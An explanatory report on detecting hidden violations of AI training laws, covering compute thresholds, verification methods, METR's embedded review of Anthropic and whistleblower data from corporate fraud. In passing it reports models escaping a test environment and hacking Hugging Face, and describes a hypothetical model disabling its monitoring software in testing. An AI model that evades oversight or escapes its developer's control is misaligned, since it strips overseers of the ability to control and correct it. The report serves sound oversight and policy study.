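# Whistleblowers and Insiders in the Detection of Hidden AI Training Violations

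## What is a hidden training violation, and who counts as an insider?

A hidden training violation occurs when a company breaks a rule about how it develops an AI model before the model's public release, and conceals the breach. Training-stage rules, the legal duties that apply while a model is in training or used only by its maker's staff, are recent. The European Union's have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in 2027. Before release, nobody outside the company has the model, so the authorities know mostly what the company tells them. If the company lies or keeps quiet, they may learn the truth only from someone who worked on or near the model.

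### Training runs and FLOP

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called parameters, or weights, which start out random. In a training run, thousands of chips process huge amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the software adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model predicts the data better. This first stage, pretraining, lasts weeks or months. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

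The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and there are two ways to calculate the total. The first uses the size of the model and its training data. Each parameter requires roughly six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the time they ran and the fraction of that speed they actually reached. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of that in practice, 30,000 chips need about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations. The two totals should roughly agree, so if a developer understates one, records of the other could reveal it.

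Legislators want to regulate the most capable models, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. They therefore use compute thresholds, a number of FLOP above which a duty applies. Compute can be known in advance because the company has to book the chips. But compute is a rough proxy for capability, since better methods can get more capability out of the same number of operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" that governments should be ready to revise or replace.

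The compute thresholds are 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the American state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the American figure matches the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required federal reports on models of that size. The order has since been rescinded, and the state laws adopted its threshold without its reporting requirement.

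### What the law requires before release

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train carries "systemic risk", roughly the potential for serious harm across the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or, as will normally happen first, of it becoming known that the model will cross it. *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, has stressed that notice can fall due before training is complete, because providers plan their computing ahead. The *General FAQ* also lists duties to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Most providers meet these duties through a Code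 of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories; Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance some other way.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have two more years to comply. The Commission could not issue fines for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

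Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and none may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic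 risk. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or by escaping its developer's control.

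Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company right at the revenue threshold.

SB 53 does not require companies to tell anyone that a training run is under way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes a design in which companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. This works for claims that have been made, but it is less obvious how it works for a run that nobody has mentioned.

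Two more states, New York and Illinois, passed frontier AI laws in 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, and the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a similar law on 6 July. Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026) explains that it takes effect on the same day, but that its requirements for safety frameworks and yearly independent audits don't start until January 2028. Both states will forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement registers companies rather than individual training runs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to identify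 the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The state office may demand more, so it could perhaps ask about individual runs later.

### Five kinds of violation

The examples below are invented.

An undeclared run is one that a developer was legally required to report but did not. For example, a company in Lyon might book 20,000 chips for four months. Its engineers know from the booking that the run will use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but its directors do not notify the Commission because they want to avoid its attention before the launch. If they intend to put the model on the EU market, they are already breaking the AI Act. If the same run took place in San Francisco, for a model that would never reach Europe, failing to report it would not violate SB 53. It would violate only the kind of licensing or run-by-run notification scheme that some researchers have proposed.

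A developer can also hide a violation by understating its compute. For example, it might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and another 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning but record only the first figure, which is below the EU threshold, while the true total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above it. This breaks the AI Act both because the developer has not given the required notice and because the technical documentation that providers must keep for the AI Office has to cover computational resources. In California, the report that SB 53 requires at a model's release covers things like the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not compute. A developer that understates its total to stay below 10^26 therefore files no false number with the state. It breaks the law by failing to do what a frontier developer must do, which an official could establish only by finding out the real number. Outside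 analysts do estimate compute, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) relied on them when it wrote in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the threshold.

Another kind of hidden violation is falsifying test results and filings. For example, a company might test whether its new model will switch off the software that monitors it, and find that it does so in 30 of 200 trials. The manager who writes the quarterly summary for California deletes those 30 trials and reports a clean result. SB 53 already prohibits this, and in the EU a false answer to a formal request from the AI Office can bring a fine. But the California ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Someone therefore has to show what the manager knew, not just that the number was wrong, and the evidence for that is in the company's internal messages and drafts and in its employees'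 memories.

A skipped safeguard is a promise that the company made and did not keep. Suppose a developer's published framework commits it to have an outside team test each new model before staff use it widely. Because a rival is about to launch, the developer gives 3,000 engineers the model a month before the testers get it. Under SB 53 this is a violation today, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. Kodama and Chen stress that this includes the security practices the framework describes. But the company writes its own framework, and a vague one is hard to break. A pledge in an internal memo or an executive's speech is not part of the framework, though a false claim to have kept it might count as a misleading statement.

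Current laws handle the fifth kind, undisclosed internal use of a dangerous model, least well. Suppose a company finishes a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, decides that it is too dangerous to sell, and sets thousands of copies to work on its own research without telling anyone. If the company assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so and withheld the summary from California, it broke SB 53. The use itself is legal, and SB 53 requires no public report on the model because the law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. The EU rules depend on whether a model is on the market. The Commission counts internal use as market placement when it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, so a model that only does research may not be covered. A general duty to disclose dangerous internal models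 would require new law.

A real case shows how much can happen at this stage without triggering a report. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines a critical safety incident as one involving death, bodily injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, so a break-in that injures nobody can fall outside the definition. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In Europe, the member of parliament Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post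 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It is unclear which authority would have known to ask about the incident if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

Violations after release are different because the public has access to the evidence. Since August 2026, EU law has required new systems that generate images or text to put a machine-readable mark in their output. Anyone can generate an image and look for the mark. If a company claims that its chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, a researcher with an account can try a few hundred phrasings in an afternoon and publish the result, and the company cannot easily prevent it. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a model kept on a private cluster, although the chips, power and money used leave some traces outside.

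### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with inside knowledge of the work, including current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and outside testers. These groups see different parts of the work. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many are running and for how long, but often little about what they compute. SB 53 places no duties on such a company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, which would have placed duties on compute providers and even auditors.

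An outside tester is a person or organisation that evaluates a model with access the developer has granted, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to use independent evaluators for most new frontier models and recommends giving them at least twenty business days. Testers are well placed to notice when a published result differs from their own, but not to notice an undeclared training run, because the developer decides which models to show them.

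What an insider does with the knowledge matters as much as where it came from. Suppose an engineer knows that her company left reinforcement learning out of its compute total. She is a whistleblower if she reports this to someone who can act on it, such as a director or the AI Office. A leaker passes confidential material to the press, the public or a rival, and the material need not concern wrongdoing. It may be next year's product plans. An employee who tells a journalist about a real violation fits both categories, and people tend to pick the word that suits their view of her. If the engineer says nothing until an investigator asks, and then answers truthfully, she is a witness. Witnesses can decide a case, but somebody has to suspect a violation before there is a case, and a well-hidden run may never raise suspicion.

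Whistleblowers can report internally, to a manager, a compliance office or an anonymous company hotline, or externally, to a regulator, a prosecutor or the police. Many report internally before going outside the company. The law and employers treat the two routes differently. Internal reporting is quick and lets a company fix an honest mistake, such as an omitted entry in a compute tally. It works poorly when the people who receive the report ordered the concealment. SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It requires large developers to brief their officers and directors on internal reports every quarter, but that duty does not extend to an officer or director whom the report accuses.

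## What can outsiders see of a training run?

A training run big enough for the law to cover needs thousands of chips, usually in a large data center that outsiders can normally find. Satellite images, power data and chip sales help them locate and measure data centers. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. To learn whether a data center is training a model, and whether the company tested that model as it promised, outsiders mostly need records that the company or its suppliers keep.

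### Declared runs, known data centers and hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the tasks governments face in checking on each other under a treaty, and a regulator checking on a company faces much the same ones. The developer declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it uses them for. The checker then has to establish that the declared uses are accurate and within the rules, that the known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centers. If all of that is true, no large violation can have taken place, because all large-scale work has been declared and is within the rules.

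A company that leaves reinforcement learning out of its compute total makes a false declaration. But if it trains a secret model in its well-known data center, each of its declarations may be true, and the checker can catch it only by accounting for all the computing done in the data center.

Baker and colleagues count chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. A finished model with a trillion parameters is about two terabytes and fits on a matchbox-sized drive.

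They also point out that the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, since a sensible violator picks the route with the lowest chance of getting caught. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of spotting a hidden data center but only a 10% chance of noticing an undeclared run in a known one. Its overall chance of catching a careful violator is then about 10%, and better satellites won't raise it. For the big AI companies, the weak part is almost certainly the known data centers, where they can run an undeclared job without needing a secret building. In California, an official doesn't even have a list of declared runs to compare with the chips.

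### Buildings, power and chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden data centers and training runs. Satellites are good at detecting the data centers. Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a meter across, which is enough to identify cooling units and see equipment arriving, and infrared cameras can detect heat from the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about nuclear sites and to plan inspections. But a thermal image of a data center looks the same whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

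Power data can roughly indicate how much computing a site does. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example need 96 days to perform 10^26 operations. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses 42 megawatts throughout, about as much as 35,000 American homes. An analyst who knew the power use, its duration and the type of chip could estimate that the site had performed roughly 10^26 operations. However, two separate runs of 5 × 10^25 would use the same amount of electricity, and neither would reach California's threshold. The chips might also have been used to answer customers' questions instead of to train a model. Wasil and colleagues think that coarse power measurements may reveal only large violations, and that identifying a forbidden training run may take more precise methods.

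Customs and sales records are useful before anyone has switched the chips on. If a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centers need, it may have an undeclared one. Banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, much as they now report suspicious payments to the US Treasury. Wasil and colleagues mention a bank's report of suspicious payments in the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. These records could help to find a hidden site, but they are not much use against a company that openly buys 100,000 chips and has a plausible use for all of them.

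Wasil and colleagues think that even on-site inspections could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept some kind of activity log. Training spread over many small sites is harder to see from outside than training at one large site, though it probably needs more staff.

### Customer records, published documents and intelligence

Many developers rent their chips, and the cloud company's customer records can show how much computing power they rented. In the invented Lyon case, a record of 20,000 chips rented for four months would show that the customer had enough computing power for a run about eight times the EU threshold. It would not prove that such a run took place, since the customer could have done many small jobs instead, but it would give an official good reason to ask. Baker and colleagues would require cloud providers to declare this kind of use. They also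 argue that a provider can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own chips before an outside authority does, so its failure to report one could be a sign of complicity.

This source currently has two large gaps. SB 53 does not cover cloud companies, and a developer that owns its data centers has no outside company hosting its training runs. Cloud company employees also count as insiders, so a tip from one of them is not really outside detection.

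Outsiders can learn a lot from published documents when a company is candid. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than its best public one. The disclosure appeared in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which also describes how the company reviews models before its own staff use them. Outsiders could not have found the model by satellite, and they learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A company with something to hide would presumably not do so.

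Companies also have to tell investors about risks. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI speeding up the company's own research. The threshold is met when capabilities progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold.

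Intelligence services have more powerful methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check whether anyone is breaking a ban on AI research. Several are ordinary spying: intercepting messages, tracking payments for rented chips, and recruiting or questioning people close to the work. Scher expects AI projects to be harder to find than the secret weapons programs of the past, because only their chips and data centers have much physical presence. Small experiments may be impossible to find. About half of the improvements in method behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took around 10^21 FLOP or less to develop, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

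Spying is also poorly suited to regulating companies. Intelligence agencies mostly work against foreign targets, and California's Attorney General cannot send one to spy on a company in San Francisco. Baker and colleagues add that other parties find it hard to verify what a spy agency reports. When the agency's source is a recruited employee, the evidence still comes from an insider.

### Six layers of verification

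Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people. Each layer should be sufficient on its own, so that if one fails, the others still work.

The first hardware layer is inside the chip, where a feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to run. That software could keep a log of what the chip computes. A related feature, Confidential Computing, protects data while the chip is working on it, so a regulator could check the log without seeing the company's secrets. Some versions of these features are already common because they protect against hackers. To work as a check on the company itself, they would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who keeps the chip in a private building and can take it apart.

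Another layer consists of network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and a tap could intercept it and look for discrepancies with the declared work. The last hardware layer uses sensors, such as power meters, to estimate all the computing the site did. The developer hands over records of its declared run, and a separate set of chips that both sides trust repeats samples of the training to see whether the results match. If the declared work accounts for much less computing than the sensors indicate, some of the computing was not declared.

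It is hard for outsiders to calculate how much computing a company did because they don't know how efficiently it used its chips. If a developer gets 40% of the chips' maximum speed but claims to get 30%, a quarter of its computing goes unreported. Baker and colleagues list estimating this efficiency as an open research problem, along with designing the taps, the trusted chips and the tamper-proof enclosures. They think a determined violator could probably get around all three hardware layers until there is substantial progress on such problems. In 2026, Scher still described some of the 28 mechanisms as not ready to use.

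The remaining layers rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to whoever ordered it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers.

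The technology that could one day show outsiders what a chip is computing is not ready, and the methods governments could use now mostly involve getting people to talk.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A company can also choose to give outsiders access. The best-documented case involves METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. METR reviewed Anthropic's claims several times in 2026, with different levels of access.

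In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but thought the report did not adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". This may well have been an honest mistake, but a reader who saw only a summary of the survey could not have found it.

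METR published its next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

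The November assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR, which took no payment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how METR also learned when each unreleased model had become available to most employees. Those dates matter for any rule on internal use, and an outsider who watches only product launches cannot know them. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

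METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. This conclusion depended partly on data about unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

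METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable commercial worry, but it leaves the public to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) disputes METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and puts the share below half once growth in the computing used for research is included. An outsider can make that argument but can't see the internal figures that might settle it.

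Even METR, a trusted outsider working inside Anthropic, had limited access. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, which was the part of the project closest to examining what the chips were doing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly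 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public sentence agreed with the company's central estimate, so this was a difference in emphasis, far from a falsified filing. But outsiders would find a real falsification just as hard to detect, because they would need both versions to notice the difference. METR had both because Anthropic provided them.

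A company that was breaking the law could choose not to invite outside evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, and that METR's staff are socially too close to people at AI companies to count as independent. In its November report, METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticized redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot make its supervisors leave. Scher's example of the stronger arrangement is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

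Anthropic widened METR's access while work on the November report was still under way. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, with Anthropic holding no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Other companies have given METR access for shorter periods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, and few of the redactions mattered to its conclusions. Reviewers like these could well notice a skipped safeguard or a doctored test result. But they are insiders too, and unlike satellite monitoring, their work depends on the company's permission.

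### Which violations need an insider

The table covers cases where the company is hiding the violation and has not yet released the model. In the last column, insiders include invited reviewers and cloud company staff. "Practical" means a regulator could realistically use the source now, so the proposed monitoring devices do not count. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Violation | Satellites, power data and chip sales | Cloud customer records | Published documents | Intelligence services | Proposed monitoring devices | Is an insider the only practical source today? |
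|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | Show a large, busy data center, but not what it is doing | Show chips and hours, if the developer rents | Little before release | Possible, mainly against foreign projects | Could reveal computing that nobody declared | **Yes**, if the developer owns its chips; otherwise cloud records could raise suspicion |
| Understated compute | Give a rough ceiling for the whole site | Give a figure to compare with the declared one, if the developer rents | Allow rough outside estimates, mostly after release | Possible but unlikely | Could measure the total and check the declared run | **Usually**; rental records or a large mismatch in power use could expose it |
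| Falsified test results or filings | Nothing | Nothing | Sometimes contain contradictions | Possible but unlikely | Could repeat the tests on the declared model | **Yes** |
| Skipped safeguard | Nothing | Nothing | Show what the company promised, but not whether it kept the promise | Possible but unlikely | Little, unless the safeguard leaves a record on the chips | **Yes** |
| Undisclosed internal use of a dangerous model | Show that chips are busy | Show that chips are busy, if the developer rents | Only what the company chooses to reveal | Possible, mainly against foreign projects | Could log which model is running | **Yes** |

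## How much financial fraud do employees uncover?

Rules on AI training are too new to have much of a record of violations, or of who exposed them. Corporate accounting fraud has a longer record, and researchers have counted who uncovered it. In the best-known American count, employees uncovered more cases than any other group, but still only about a sixth of the total.

### Who exposed 216 frauds

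Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including those at Enron and WorldCom. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. Law firms sue almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a big fraud is unlikely to surface without a suit, but many of these suits have no merit. Keeping only American companies with at least $750 million in assets left 501 suits. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million, and a few special types, such as those about the conduct of mutual funds. They also dropped 14 cases in which the company seemed to have settled just to avoid bad publicity. None of the remaining 216 cases reached a verdict, so some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

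Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles per case to work out who exposed each fraud. A law student and at least one of the researchers classified every case independently, and the researchers repeated the classification a year later. They looked for whoever had set the scandal in motion, who is not always the person the press calls the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it. To check the dates they had picked, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20% on average over two days. The researchers had therefore probably found the right moment in most cases.

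Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit when a fraud comes out but have good reasons to stay anonymous. The study therefore also credited them with exposing a fraud if bets against the company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before the exposure. This raised their total from 5 cases to 22.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's managers or board revealed the fraud. The study excludes these because nobody knows how many other frauds boards stop early and quietly. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

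| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
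| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

An earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), attributed 19% of cases to employees, 16% to industry regulators, 14% each to auditors and the media, and 6% to the SEC. These percentages shift easily with the classification. When Dyck, Morse and Zingales reclassified ten of the companies' own disclosures as detections by short sellers, the employee share fell from 18.3% to 17.1%, although the employee count stayed at 26.

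Employees probably uncovered somewhat more of the frauds than this count shows. If an employee tipped off a reporter and the article named no source, the case is credited to the media, and the paper acknowledges that it could have missed such tips. Auditors also have inside knowledge, as METR did at Anthropic. Employees and auditors together account for 42 of the 152 cases, or 28%, so people outside both groups still uncovered most of the frauds.

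Dyck and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to how hard it is to get information. Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while short sellers have to search through financial reports. In the paper's statistical model, groups that had to rely on outside information were about 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. The effect faded when the researchers gave larger frauds more weight, presumably because a big enough scandal justifies the effort of searching. But a secret training run has no published accounts, so even a highly motivated journalist would have none to search.

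### Where employees could win a reward

Of the whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Under the False Claims Act, however, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can bring a qui tam suit and collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are far more likely to have this option than employees in other industries.

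Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) but only 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Three qui tam cases in the sample had already settled, paying the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

The paper also tested other explanations for the healthcare effect. People in closely regulated industries might feel a stronger duty to report, but employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to expose fraud. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, so more people see what the bosses are doing. Employees did expose more fraud in flatter organisations, but controlling for this did not shrink the healthcare effect.

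Another worry is that rewards attract baseless claims. The study found no sign of this, since 13 of the 30 healthcare suits (43%) had been discarded as frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere. But the data cover only shareholder suits, so they would not include a false tip that went to an agency such as the SEC and never led to a suit.

Seven cases is also a small number. If someone other than an employee had exposed two of these frauds, the healthcare share would have been 29%. And in some of the seven cases, the whistleblowers do not seem to have been seeking a reward. The vice president who exposed the fraud at HealthSouth brought no qui tam suit, and a court later sentenced him to 27 months. At PhyCor, the whistleblowers were doctors who may have wanted better working conditions. The comparison is decent evidence that large rewards bring employees forward, but it does not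 show how much of the gap the money caused. Later studies have tested that more directly.

### Fraud against the employer

Tips look more effective in a much larger survey. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members to describe the largest case each has recently investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of all cases, or slightly more if some anonymous tips also came from employees. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was detected.

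However, the survey covers only fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. Suppose a bookkeeper approves fake invoices from a firm she secretly owns. Her employer is the victim and wants to catch her, so it pays for audits and a hotline, and a colleague who notices something odd can tell the boss. Whistleblowers in the survey who went to a person instead of using a formal channel most often chose their direct supervisor.

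Reporting is different when the company itself is the culprit, as with a hidden training run, because the people who receive the report may have planned the violation. The shareholder suits that Dyck and colleagues studied are therefore a closer match than the ACFE cases, and their 17% is a better starting point than the ACFE's 43%.

The ACFE figures suggest that fraud lasts longer when more powerful people commit it. Frauds by ordinary employees typically lasted 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. Financial statement fraud, the survey's nearest equivalent to a falsified filing, typically lasted 24 months. If a hidden 96-day training run came to light 23 months after it began, it would have been over for about 20 months. A regulator could still fine the company but could not stop the training, and the company might have been using the model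 all that time.

### The frauds that nobody found

Both studies include only frauds that somebody discovered, so they can show what share of those frauds employees uncovered, but not how likely an employee is to expose any given fraud.

Suppose 100 companies each hide a violation. If employees expose ten of them and journalists expose another ten, employees have made half of the discoveries. If employees still expose ten but journalists expose 70, the employees' share drops to an eighth, even though the chance that an employee will expose a given company is 10% in both cases.

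Getting from the share to the chance requires an estimate of how many frauds stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) bases its estimate on the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, and all of them needed a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to check the books carefully, while journalists and short sellers were looking for the next Enron among Andersen's old clients. Companies with other auditors faced less suspicion. This made the collapse a natural experiment, an event that happens to treat two similar groups differently.

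The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because these frauds began before the extra scrutiny, it could not have deterred them.

In each group, the proportion of companies with an exposed fraud is the proportion committing fraud multiplied by the chance of exposure. The estimate relies on the assumptions that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, which makes their chance of exposure 1. The normal chance of exposure is then the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at the former Andersen clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients, the normal chance would be one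 in three.

The paper's best estimate is close to that, at 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). It combines frauds that auditors detected (0.29) with corrections of past accounts that went beyond clerical errors (0.34). The figure was 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases and 0.47 for a broader set of securities frauds, but the paper treats these as less reliable because a new auditor would have little chance of finding something like price fixing. Dividing the known securities frauds by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

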